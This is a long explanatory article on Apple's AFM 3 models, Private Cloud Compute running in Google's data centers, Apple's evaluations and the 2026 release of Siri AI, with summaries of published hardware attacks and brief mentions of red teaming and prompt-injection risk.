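
output = (σ(X × W₁) ⊙ m) × W₂

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each intermediate result by its own entry in the mask. A zero entry cancels that result, so the device does not need the column of W₁ that produced it or the row of W₂ that would have used it. The small model scores every column based on the request, and the highest-scoring columns stay. Training adjusts both models together, so the large one also learns to group parameters that are useful for the same kinds of requests. Requests that called for similar skills led to similar selections.

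In the main experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters used 3 billion of them for each request. It scored 8 percentage points higher on coding and 5 higher on math than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, even though the ordinary model was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored only slightly lower than the full 9-billion-parameter model. Choosing and loading the parameters took less than 0.1 seconds per request.

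These results make Apple's design credible, but AFM 3 Core Advanced differs from the models in the paper. It is larger than all of them, and the largest had 12 billion parameters. It also reselects which parameters to use during an answer, whereas Hou and colleagues kept one selection throughout. Apple has not compared it with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, a test that would show how much the other 16 billion parameters contribute.

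Independent work has not filled that gap. *Paging the Experts* (2026) showed that a mixture-of-experts model can generate text on an iPhone while loading its experts from flash storage. The experiments used one phone and did not test whether the answers were better than those of a smaller model that fits in working memory.

### How the server model divides its work

AFM 3 Cloud is an improved version of the server model Apple introduced in 2025. Apple calls the design a parallel-track mixture of experts. A large model has to run on several chips at once, and the chips lose time whenever they stop to exchange results.

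Tensor parallelism, the usual way to split a model across chips, divides the work within every layer and has the chips exchange results twice per layer. Apple instead divides the model into several smaller ones, called tracks, that run in parallel. Each track processes a block of several layers on its own before the tracks combine their results. With L layers in total and D layers in a block, the number of exchanges falls from 2L to L ÷ D. A 48-layer model with four-layer blocks would need 12 exchanges instead of 96, a reduction of 87.5 percent.

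Every other layer in a track contains experts. The model uses the standard method of routing each token to a few of them, because a server has enough working memory to hold them all. Each track has its own experts, so routing does not require more communication between tracks.

Apple also limited how much text most layers process. Three layers in a row use only the nearest 4,096 tokens, and the fourth uses the whole text. This saves memory on long documents while still letting the model connect a question with something many pages earlier.

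Apple compressed the 2025 server model with a format designed for the surface images in video games. The format packs 36 parameters into 128 bits, about 3.56 bits each, and Apple's graphics processors have built-in circuits for unpacking it. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 80.0 to 79.2 percent.

Apple says it changed the design for AFM 3 Cloud to make training more stable and to help the model recall and reason about information in its input. It has not said how many tracks or experts the new model has. It has said nothing about the design of Cloud Pro except that it optimized that model for Nvidia's chips.

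### Apple's evaluations

For its main evaluation, Apple had its own graders compare the new and old models' answers to the same prompts. They considered whether each answer followed the instructions, was truthful and was well presented. The published shares do not add up to 100 percent, presumably because they leave out ties, which Apple counted separately in its 2025 tests.

| New system compared with its predecessor | New preferred | Old preferred | Ties | New system's share without ties |
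|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

The same result can look weak or strong depending on whether ties are counted. Graders preferred AFM 3 Core on fewer than half of the text prompts, but on about two-thirds of those where they had a preference. Excluding ties hides how often users would notice no difference, which was more than half the time for image understanding with AFM 3 Cloud.

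Apple switched between the two methods. It reported that graders preferred AFM 3 Core's understanding of images "more than 61 percent of the time", but counted only cases in which they had a preference. That figure is comparable to those in the last column, where it would be the lowest. Comparing it with the 45.6 percent for text would wrongly suggest that the model had improved more on images.

AFM 3 Cloud improved by a large margin under either method. AFM 3 Core improved less, which is understandable because it has about as many parameters as its predecessor. Neither result shows how much Gemini contributed, because Apple also changed the data, the amount of training and, for the server model, the design. Apple has not published a comparison with a version trained without Gemini's outputs, which would help separate these effects.

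Apple reported Cloud Pro's advantage over AFM 3 Cloud differently, as relative improvements of about 10 percent in overall satisfaction with text answers, 14 percent for understanding images, and 14 percent for math. A relative improvement of 10 percent is usually less than 10 percentage points. If graders were satisfied with 60 percent of AFM 3 Cloud's answers, they would be satisfied with 66 percent of Cloud Pro's.

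Apple did not publish the underlying satisfaction scores, but its reported gains put upper limits on them. Apple says AFM 3 Cloud improved satisfaction by about 36 percent over the 2025 server model. Combined with the further gain of about 10 percent, that multiplies the 2025 score by about 1.5 (1.36 × 1.10). If satisfaction is a percentage that cannot exceed 100, the 2025 model scored at most about 67 percent and AFM 3 Cloud at most about 91 percent.

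Listeners also rated Siri's new voices on a five-point scale. AFM 3 Core Advanced scored 4.15, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. On conversational text, it scored 4.24, compared with 3.82.

All these comparisons are with Apple's earlier systems, so they can help someone decide whether to update an iPhone but don't show how Siri AI compares with ChatGPT or the Gemini app. Apple did not say how many prompts it used or whether the graders knew which model had written each answer. It tested pre-release versions and said it would continue improving them.

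### The 2025 baseline and the promised report

Apple's 2025 models set a fairly low bar. Its technical report that year included outside competitors, and the server model scored below all three of them on MMLU:

| Server model | MMLU | Math problems in several languages (MGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's server model, 2025 | 80.2% | 87.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 84.9% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 90.3% |
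| Qwen-3-235B (Alibaba) | 87.5% | 92.0% |

GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time. Apple's on-device model did better against its competitors, scoring 67.9 percent on MMLU, above Google's Gemma-3-4B at 62.8 but below Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B at 75.1.

Apple reported that human graders rated its 2025 server model favorably against Llama 4 Scout, although the model had scored lower on every published test. People may prefer an answer because it is clear or follows the requested format, while MMLU measures only whether the chosen answer is correct. The preferences Apple reported in 2026 therefore cannot be converted into test scores. AFM 3 Cloud's lead over the 2025 model also does not show whether it has caught up with the competitors that were ahead in 2025.

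In June, Apple promised a technical report with updated evaluations and benchmarks "later this summer". It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple had not disclosed AFM 3 Core Advanced's test results, its input and output length limits, or details of its training data and methods. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not published a model card for it either, a standard document that describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails.

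Simon assembled an unofficial one from Apple's statements and outside measurements. AFM 3 Core Advanced came last of four models on 20 math problems, but used about a third as much energy as the best of the open models. Twenty problems are too few for a precise ranking. The result is unsurprising, because Apple advises against using the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning in its developer guide. Developers cannot keep a particular version of the model, so a later test may give a different result.

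Simon's tests do not cover the server models. The only evidence that Cloud Pro is similar in quality to Gemini's frontier models is Subramanya's statement. He knows the models well but was helping to promote them, and the claim is hard to test without knowing which Gemini models he meant.

### Safety training and guardrail models

Apple tries to prevent harmful answers by training the main models and by checking requests and answers with separate software. It starts from a list of sensitive subjects, which in 2025 had 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including hate speech and controversial topics. Apple uses the list to build tests and to decide what the models should handle with care.

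During training, Apple includes examples of how to respond to such subjects in the languages it supports. It then has people try to provoke bad answers, a practice called red teaming. According to the 2025 report, Apple ran these tests for individual features and regions, because a word that is harmless in one country may be a slur in another. Apple also built adapters with additional safety training for particular features.

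Guardrail models are smaller models that screen requests for harmful content before the main model answers them. Simon found two on the MacBook, each with 300 million parameters. One classifies text and the other checks images. The system log also listed a text filter and a set of tokens that the main model may not produce. The guardrail models run separately and have their own tokenizer, so Apple can update them without changing AFM 3 Core Advanced. The guardrail models used about a third of the 2.1 gigabytes that Simon measured.

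A separate check is especially useful for a distilled model. If one of Apple's models learned from Gemini's outputs to answer a dangerous question, a guardrail model trained on other data might still block the answer. Guardrails help less with subtler tendencies, such as a slant in describing political disputes, because each answer may look harmless on its own. Apple has not said how it checked Gemini's outputs before training on them.

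Apple's 2025 report also mentions hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact, and prompt injection, which is an attack using hidden instructions. In June 2026 Apple said its latest models showed "significant progress" on responsible AI, but it gave no figures for harmful answers, wrongly refused requests or successful attacks.

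## Running Apple's largest model in Google's data centers

AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the only one of Apple's server models that runs outside Apple's data centers. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced it was extending Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to Google Cloud, where servers with Nvidia processors would run the model. This was the first time Apple had put PCC on machines it does not own.

### Why Apple used Nvidia chips and Google's buildings

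Apple says it turned to Google and Nvidia for "the most demanding tasks", such as complex reasoning, but has not explained why its own chips could not handle them. The plan had leaked five days earlier through The Information, according to *Report details Apple's plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri* (Mendes, 2026).

Apple may not have had enough servers. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, says the new operating systems need more computing power than Apple's own chips can supply. Apple has not confirmed this.

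Speed is another likely reason. A server has to read a model's active parameters from memory for each token it produces. According to the manufacturers, Apple's M2 Ultra can read about 800 gigabytes a second and Nvidia's B200 about 8,000. If each token required reading 50 gigabytes, a single M2 Ultra could produce at most 16 tokens a second for one user, and a B200 at most 160. Apple has not disclosed the size of Cloud Pro or which Nvidia chip it uses, so these numbers only illustrate the difference.

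Using Google's technology to build a model did not force Apple to run it in Google's data centers, since the other four AFM 3 models also drew on Gemini and run on Apple's chips. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, called the security design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem" and attributed the arrangement to Apple's dependence on Google for its models.

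Apple also has not said why it runs Cloud Pro on Nvidia's processors after training AFM 3 on Google's TPUs. If Apple had used TPUs, Google would have supplied both the data center and the chips that process users' unencrypted data. With Nvidia's chips, a second company can vouch for the machine, which may be part of why Apple chose them.

The move fits the wording of the January statement, which mentioned only Apple devices and PCC, but Apple has changed what PCC means. In 2024, Apple described PCC as a system built with its own chips. It now defines PCC by the five requirements and says other companies' hardware can meet them.

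### The three hardware protections

Cloud companies have long encrypted data stored on disks and crossing networks, but that doesn't protect data in a server's working memory. Most cloud customers run their programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. The host software that manages them can normally read their memory, and so can an administrator who controls the host.

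Confidential computing closes much of that gap with hardware that isolates and encrypts data while a program is using it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, describes parts from three companies.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect the virtual machine on the main processor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and can attest to what is running inside, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. An administrator who copied an ordinary virtual machine's memory while it was summarizing an email would get the email, but with TDX they would get only encrypted data, because the key stays in the processor.

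The model runs on Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors, so TDX alone would leave the most important part of the work exposed. In confidential mode, these processors isolate the work from other software and encrypt data traveling between components. Nvidia says they can also prove that they are genuine and unaltered before receiving sensitive data.

Google's Titan chip checks how the physical server starts. An attacker who changes the firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system, could control everything that loads afterwards. According to Google Cloud, each machine verifies its software cryptographically as it starts and gets access to Google's network only if the check succeeds. Each Titan chip also has its own keys for attesting to its firmware, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. Google developed Titan to protect itself from attackers, and in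 PCC the chip also gives Apple evidence about Google's machines.

### What Apple added

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented the design at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco that June. He argued that cloud AI needs more than confidential computing and offered a four-level scale, described in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). At level 0, users rely on the operator's promises. Level 1 adds sealed servers that auditors can check, and level 2 adds public verification and measures against targeting individuals. Level 3 also defends against hardware tampering and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or memory use. Apple wrote the scale and says its system meets the top level, so the scale is more useful as a list of threats than as a rating.

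Apple describes several safeguards beyond the standard hardware features:

- **A ledger of hardware.** Apple records every Google Cloud component in the PCC fleet in a ledger that allows additions but no undetected changes. This makes it harder for someone in the supply chain to slip in a compromised server or replace a part. Apple has not said whether outsiders will be able to inspect the ledger.
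- **Two independent vendors.** For any component that could leak user data if compromised, hardware from at least two unrelated companies has to support the attestation. A thief with one vendor's secret keys could not pass off a fake server alone.
- **A separate process for reading requests.** Data arriving from the network may be malformed on purpose to exploit a bug. Apple confines the program that first reads it, so a successful attack there does not immediately reach the rest of the server.
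- **Frequent restarts.** Several requests share the software that runs the model. Apple replaces that software after a short time, which limits how long an intruder could stay in it.
- **Isolated keys.** A separate confidential virtual machine, closed to outside input, holds the keys that the server uses to prove its identity. An attacker who takes over the software handling requests should not be able to copy them.
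- **Published software.** Apple says it will publish all the programs for inspection. It also worked with Google on open-source host software, so researchers can examine the layer underneath Apple's virtual machines.
- **Apple's approval.** An Apple device trusts only PCC software that Apple has signed. If Google loaded its own version, the device would refuse to send the request.

The benefit of requiring two vendors depends on how independent their weaknesses are. If an attacker had a 1 percent chance of obtaining each vendor's keys, and the two chances were independent, the chance of obtaining both would be 0.01 percent. A method that works against both vendors would remove most of that advantage. Apple has not said which two companies vouch for each component.

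Open code also has limits without reproducible builds, which Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's original system lacked. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 confidential computing projects, including some based on TDX, and found that few had reproducible builds. Neither Apple nor Google promised them for the new servers in its announcement.

### How a request's path differs

A request for Cloud Pro still uses the anonymous tokens and relay that PCC used before, if Apple has kept the design as it says. The main changes are at the server:

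| | Apple's data centers | Google's data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Processors that run the model | Apple's | Nvidia's |
| Hardware that supports attestation | Apple's | At least two vendors' for sensitive components |
| Where the server keeps its attested keys | Secure Enclave | Separate confidential virtual machine |
| Company that approves the PCC software | Apple | Apple |

The isolated reading process handles the encrypted request first. The text then passes over a protected connection from the Intel processor to the Nvidia processors, which run the model.

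The user's device may not check every server itself. The contents page of Apple's security guide, in a July version captured by ConductAtlas, lists "transitive trust," in which one PCC server validates another on the device's behalf. It also lists an agent that coordinates tools across several servers. Transitive trust would suit tasks with many steps, since the phone would not have to approve each new connection, but a flaw in the first server's checks could expose data to the next one. It is unclear from the page whether Apple uses this method to reach Google's servers.

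Users do not choose where Apple processes a request. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked what evidence people could get about the location, and whether companies with regulated data could keep requests in a particular region. PCC lets users review, on their devices, a log of the server software that ran, but this would not necessarily show which country a hospital's data went to.

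### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around confidential computing hardware. The attacks generally require control of the host software or physical access to the machine, and a cloud company like Google has both.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Lübeck published *TDXdown*, an attack on Intel's TDX by a malicious host. The host could not read the protected memory, but it could interrupt the virtual machine so often that it followed the program almost one instruction at a time. Intel had built in a defense against this, but the researchers bypassed it. The sequence of instructions can reveal secrets, including cryptographic keys, if it depends on them. Intel issued a partial fix.

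Physical attacks are harder to fix with an update. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. They could not directly decrypt the data passing between the two, but the same data written to the same location always looked the same when encrypted. They used those repetitions to recover the keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. Someone with these keys can make an unprotected machine look protected.

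The team also used the stolen Intel keys to undermine Nvidia's protection by making it appear that a genuine Nvidia processor was attached to a secure server. This is a concern for Apple's two-vendor rule, because a break in one company's hardware may weaken the assurance from another. Intel says TDX was not designed to stop an attacker who physically interferes with the memory.

Apple says it does "not rely solely" on confidential computing to stop attackers with privileged access outside the virtual machine. It also applies its transparency rules to the host software and firmware, which is a strong defense against attacks through software. To carry out an attack like *TDXdown*, Google would have to run altered host software, which should fail attestation, or find a flaw in the approved version.

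This protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the server. The ledger should make keys stolen from a server outside the PCC fleet useless, which blocks the cheapest version of TEE.fail. But because it lists components, it does not show whether someone has attached a device to a listed server. Apple has described factory photographs, tamper switches and inspections for its own servers, but its June post does not describe equivalent checks inside Google's buildings. An attacker there would still have trouble finding a particular person's requests, since PCC hides who sent them and spreads them over many servers.

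Nobody has publicly demonstrated any of these attacks on PCC in Google Cloud. The attacks show which protections can fail, but how they would affect Apple's system depends on details Apple has not yet published.

### Whether Google can read the data

Nvidia says that with its technology "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Craig Federighi has said Apple never stores the data. InfoQ goes furthest and overstates the protection, describing the system as cryptographic proof that no operator, including Google, can access the data. Cryptography can show that approved software is running on hardware with valid keys, but this only prevents Google from reading the data if the software has no serious flaws and the hardware is intact.

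If the protections work as described, Apple's design protects well against the risks most users would worry about. A curious Google employee or a thief with an administrator's password would get only encrypted data, and Google's commercial systems would have no ordinary way to collect Siri requests for advertising or for training Gemini.

A deliberate effort by Google as a company would be harder to rule out. The same is true of Private AI Compute, Google's own service for private AI requests. Its outside auditor concluded that Google had limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Apple's version gives Google less power, because Google cannot approve the software and the attestation also involves other companies' hardware. To get at the data, Google would probably need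 a physical attack or an unknown flaw, and it would risk one of its most important business relationships if anyone found out.

If Apple delivers what it promised, outsiders will also be able to inspect more of Apple's system in Google's data centers than of Google's own service. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private AI servers, calls Apple's PCC the current state of the art. It says Google's service is hard to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the compiled programs.

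Sandhu asked what would happen if Google had to comply with a government order that Apple would have fought in court. An order to hand over stored conversations should produce nothing readable, because PCC is supposed to delete them and Google has no keys. An order to tamper with a server would be more dangerous. Courts could also order Apple to approve altered software, wherever the servers are, but that version would have to appear in the public log. InfoQ notes that the companies have not said which Google Cloud regions they use, so outsiders can't tell which governments could get physical access to the machines.

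Extra hardware does not protect users from Apple itself. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated that an approved program can misuse data, and this weakness remains however many vendors certify the server. They add that reviewers would have to examine the model's parameters, settings and outgoing connections as well as its conventional code. A neural network can respond to particular inputs in ways that nobody can find by reading code.

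### What Apple has delivered since June

Apple did not have all the protections in place when it announced the expansion. It said the servers in Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set" during the summer preview, while developers and volunteers tested the new operating systems. It did not list which protections were missing at the start, so people who tried Siri AI that summer could not know how closely the servers matched the published design.

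Siri AI left the preview on September 14. As of early December, Apple does not appear to have announced that it had finished adding the protections. It may have finished without announcing it, since the plan implied that they would be ready for the release. But that implied deadline is the only evidence users have, and Apple has always argued for PCC on the grounds that people should not have to take its word.

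Judging by the public record, the promised documentation is also incomplete. Krstić's talk took place in June as planned. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Apple then expanded the front page of its security guide on July 7, but the update described existing principles and did not change how the system works. None of the topics on the new page mentioned Google Cloud, and the entry on hardware still referred to "custom-built server hardware", which describes Apple's machines. Apple made a smaller change on August 14, and that version was still in place on October 21, the date of the last capture in ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*. ConductAtlas tracks the front page, so it could have missed changes to the guide's chapters.

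Apple had promised the guide's Google Cloud update and details of the research program for "later this year", so neither was overdue in early December. It had also promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its rewards program. This would improve considerably on the existing tools, because the Virtual Research Environment simulates a server on a Mac and cannot reproduce Google's hardware. There is no sign that Apple has opened this access.

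In a report published by Apple (2026), Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it prepares PCC servers. The audit covered only the year to April 30, 2026, which ended more than five weeks before Apple announced the expansion. Dittmar and colleagues also finished their tests before June.

The most serious flaw an outsider has described since then was in Apple's original software. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Drinor Selmanaj explains the discovery, for which Apple paid $150,000. When a PCC server starts, a program with full control of the machine downloads and unpacks the rest of the software. The program did not check where the unpacked files would go, so an attacker who controlled the server's configuration could place files anywhere on the server. Selmanaj used the flaw in the Virtual Research Environment to send the server's operating measurements to an outside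 machine. One function that should have checked the configuration was empty in the published source code.

The attack required control over the server's configuration, which an ordinary user does not have, and Selmanaj did not demonstrate it on Apple's live servers. The flaw still matters for the servers in Google Cloud because the program containing it was part of the software Apple had approved, so attestation would have confirmed that a server was running that program. Selmanaj could find the flaw because Apple had published the program and a way to run it. Researchers do not yet appear to have the same tools for the servers running Cloud Pro.

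## Siri AI from its postponement to its release

Apple released Siri AI, the assistant that uses these models, on September 14, 2026. Press reports had led iPhone owners to expect a new Siri about six months sooner.

### The slip from iOS 26.4 to iOS 27

At the start of 2026, reporters expected Apple to rebuild Siri in two stages. The personalized Siri announced in 2024 would arrive in the spring with iOS 26.4. In January, Bloomberg reported that a version able to hold long conversations, as ChatGPT does, would follow in the fall with iOS 27.

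In February, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that in internal tests of the first stage, Siri sometimes failed to process requests properly or took too long to answer. They also said Apple was considering moving some features to iOS 26.5 or iOS 27. At the end of March, the first test version of iOS 26.5 came out without the new Siri. MacRumors' *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* (2026) concluded that Apple had probably moved the features to iOS 27.

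MacRumors pointed out that Apple had never publicly mentioned iOS 26.4 and, since the 2025 delay, had promised only that the new Siri would launch in 2026. Missing iOS 26.4 therefore broke no public promise, and the evidence for a second delay comes from unnamed sources. The problems they described are plausible, since Apple had blamed the first delay on poor reliability. The two-stage plan may also have become less appealing as the spring went on, because Apple would have been releasing an assistant it meant to replace within months.

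### From the June announcement to the September release

Apple presented Siri AI on June 8 and let developers install a test version the same day. Reviewers could now check Apple's claims with their own messages and photos, whereas in 2024 nobody outside the company had been able to try the personalized Siri. Some had to wait for access, however. In *Siri ai not working*, a post on Apple's developer forum, Chdy complained of getting through a waiting list and still being unable to use the assistant.

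Apple added many features that were not in the 2024 plan. Siri AI can search the web to answer questions, such as when the next solar eclipse will be visible, and the user can follow up on almost any answer. Conversations sync through iCloud, so the user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. A Siri mode in the Camera app answers questions about whatever is in front of the lens. It can estimate the nutritional content of a plate of food or, in the US, split a restaurant bill among friends. Siri AI also drafts text almost anywhere the user can type. In Mail and Messages, it imitates how the user normally writes to the recipient, so it will use short bullet points in an email to a manager who usually gets them.

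Siri AI's quality varied over the summer. Apple released the third test version of iOS 27 on July 6, according to MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 3* (2026). PhoneArena's *Apple iOS 27 Beta 3* judged it worse than the second, with more incorrect answers, less detail and some slower replies. Siri also tended to stop listening before the reviewer had finished speaking. Reviews from June and July therefore describe software that Apple was still changing.

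### What became of the three promised abilities

*Personal context*, which lets Siri AI search messages, emails, photos, files and notes by meaning, shipped in September. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* gives examples such as "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" and a request for the lease that a landlord emailed last month. These resemble Apple's 2024 examples of the podcast and the driver's license. The main limit is still that Siri AI can search other companies' apps only if they are connected to Spotlight. Someone who makes plans in an unconnected messaging app will get answers based on only part of their correspondence.

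*On-screen awareness* shipped too. Users can ask Siri to translate a menu or summarize a document they are viewing. Siri can also act on what it finds. In its September announcement, quoted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026), Apple gave the example of someone viewing a sports team's website and asking Siri to add all the upcoming home games to the calendar. That is harder than the 2024 example of saving one address from a text message, because Siri has to pick out several dates and leave out the away games.

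*Actions inside apps* shipped only in part. Siri AI can do much more in Apple's own apps. It can move a meeting, send a day's photos to a friend, or get directions with a stop at a coffee shop, and it accepts several tasks in one request. Support for other companies' apps was further behind. Apple said in September that users could "continue" to text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible, which implies that Siri could already do those things. Apple said newer actions, such as drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook, finding a homework assignment in Notability and adding a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy, would come "soon".

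Apple cannot finish this third ability alone because it depends on other developers, and those who would rather keep people inside their own apps have little reason to take part. MacRumors wrote that Apple had "delivered on the features originally promised" in 2024. That is a fair description of the first two abilities but overstates what Apple had delivered of the third, at least as of September.

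### Languages, devices and limits

Apple kept the "beta" label on Siri AI at its public release, as MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) had anticipated in May. The label warns users to expect mistakes. It may also help protect Apple against another complaint that it advertised a finished product.

Siri AI worked only in English at first. At its September 9 event, Apple promised five more languages for October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple delivered them on October 26 with iOS 27.2. *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages* (Blake, 2026) adds that Apple plans to support traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

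That would make 10 of the 16 languages in which Apple Intelligence works. The other six are Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese. Most speakers of the first five live in the European Union, where Siri AI is not available on iPhones, and mainland China uses simplified Chinese. Apple evidently gave priority to languages spoken where it could offer the assistant to many phone owners, though it has not given this as its reason.

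Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later, or one of a few other recent models. Apple Watch owners need a compatible iPhone nearby. The more expressive voices and better dictation require the 20-billion-parameter model, which needs an even newer device. Children under 13 cannot use Siri AI.

Apple sets daily limits on features that use its server models. It has not said how many requests it allows, and says the limit can vary with how complex a request is and how busy the system is. At the September event, Apple's Lilian Rincon confirmed that most iCloud+ plans would include more access, 9to5Mac reported. By late October, Apple was still describing the paid access as a future offer and had not announced a price.

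Besides adding languages, the October update let Siri AI recall past conversations, according to MacRumors. *Everything new in iOS 27.2* (Pandey, 2026) also lists suggested actions in Messages. Apple was testing iOS 27.3 in November.

### Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU

Availability at release depended on the place and the type of device:

| | iPhone and iPad | Mac and Vision Pro | Apple Watch |
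|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Yes | No |
| Mainland China | No | No | No |
| Most other countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The split in the first row results from the EU's Digital Markets Act. The law requires Apple to give competitors free access to the same iPhone and iPad features that its own services use. Apple may take security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. The European Commission applies these duties to iOS and iPadOS but not to macOS or visionOS, so people in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone. They also can't use it on an Apple Watch, because the watch depends on the iPhone.

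To match Siri AI, a competing assistant would need to search a user's messages and operate other apps. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that EU regulators wanted it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access of this kind as soon as Siri AI launched. An outside assistant could then send messages, make purchases and open files without the user watching. Apple warned that attackers can hijack such systems to steal passwords and photos.

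Apple had designed a go-between called Trusted System Agent to let other assistants use the same capabilities more safely. The company proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

The Commission disputed that account. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed "a few contacts" with Apple but said Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

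Apple's security concern is real, because an outside assistant with this much access would be an attractive target for prompt injection. But by designing the agent, Apple accepted that competitors could eventually have safe access, so the disagreement seems to be largely about timing. Apple's plan could have given Siri AI a head start of up to 18 months, during which iPhone owners would have got used to it. Apple might reply that rushing a system for outside assistants would endanger those same owners. Apple did not explain in its statement how the agent would work, so outsiders cannot judge whether 18 months was reasonable.

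Apple gave no date for a European release on phones. The restriction was still in force on October 27, when Nicolas (2026) published *Siri AI*, a report for German readers on the new languages. Germans could use the assistant on a Mac, but not in German.

### The position in China

Apple said in June that neither Siri AI nor its other new AI features would be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. Companies there must register public AI services with the government, which also controls what those services may say about politics.

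The collaboration with Google adds to Apple's difficulty in China. China blocks Google's services, and Google has no cloud data centers on the mainland, so Apple could not run AFM 3 Cloud Pro there as it does elsewhere. The smaller models are a less obvious problem because they run without contacting Google, but a regulator might still object to models that learned from Gemini's answers. In 2025, Apple reportedly planned to use its own models in China with a filter from Alibaba.

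A Chinese version may also protect privacy less well. A picture caption in *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) refers to Apple having revealed how the features work in China, "likely without privacy protections". This is 9to5Mac's expectation, not a statement by Apple. It would fit with a Chinese partner processing requests on its own servers, because Apple's guarantees apply only to Private Cloud Compute.

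### What reviewers found

Reviewers mostly agreed that Siri AI followed conversations much better than the old Siri. The reviewer for Techlicious asked a test version to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked which other alarms were set around that time. Siri listed those for 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when told to do the same with "those". But the reviewer found a couple of the headline features still disappointing.

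D. Griffin Jones of Cult of Mac repeated Apple's June demonstrations with personal files. Jones asked Siri to compare the Macintosh Plus and the Apple IIGS using two brochures from the mid-1980s, and Siri produced a table of specifications. Siri then found an email exchange with a reader from more than a year earlier about failing capacitors in old computers, explained the failures with sources, and drafted an email to that reader. Jones thought this compared well with Apple's demonstration. The test is useful because it required several of the new abilities in a row and used a mailbox that Apple had not prepared.

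Reviewers disagreed more about how Siri AI compared with other assistants. Dhruv Bhutani tested it alongside Gemini for two days and was impressed, calling it a solid start (Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, 2026). After a week, John Velasco praised its grasp of context but found it nowhere near as capable or versatile as Gemini (Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*). Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* called the assistant "practical but plain".

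Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people wanted Siri to do. Ryan Christoffel of 9to5Mac, who uses AI mostly as a replacement for search, was satisfied after more than a month (*iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, 2026). TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* likewise credited Apple with understanding what most people want from AI.

Federico Viticci of MacStories, who uses AI agents for demanding work, was more critical and reported "many" flaws after a month with the test version. In his review of the finished iOS 27, which Tsai also quotes, he rated the underlying models below the competition for anything beyond simple questions and compared the Siri app to the chatbots of two years earlier. He also wanted an "agent mode", in which an assistant works through a long task by itself. But he was impressed that Siri AI can do things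 inside Apple's apps that no other company's agent can, although the actions are simple and the results imperfect.

That advantage comes from Apple's control of the iPhone and would exist with any capable model. The cause of the weakness in reasoning is harder to identify. Viticci's judgment suggests that building on Gemini did not make Siri as good as the Gemini app, but a small model on the phone would naturally give a weaker answer than Cloud Pro, and ordinary users cannot see which of Apple's models answered a question. For the same reason, reviewers could not measure Google's contribution, although Raymond Wong of Gizmodo credited Gemini with giving Siri "a much-needed brain transplant".

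The finished version also drew mixed reviews. David Pogue, a former technology columnist for the New York Times, gave it 125 tests and called it a "life changer" that replaces most Google searches. In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell agreed that it works well, though not perfectly, and said the hard part was remembering to use it after years of avoiding Siri. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* describes how Siri AI did better than expected on five tasks the reviewer usually gave to ChatGPT's voice mode.

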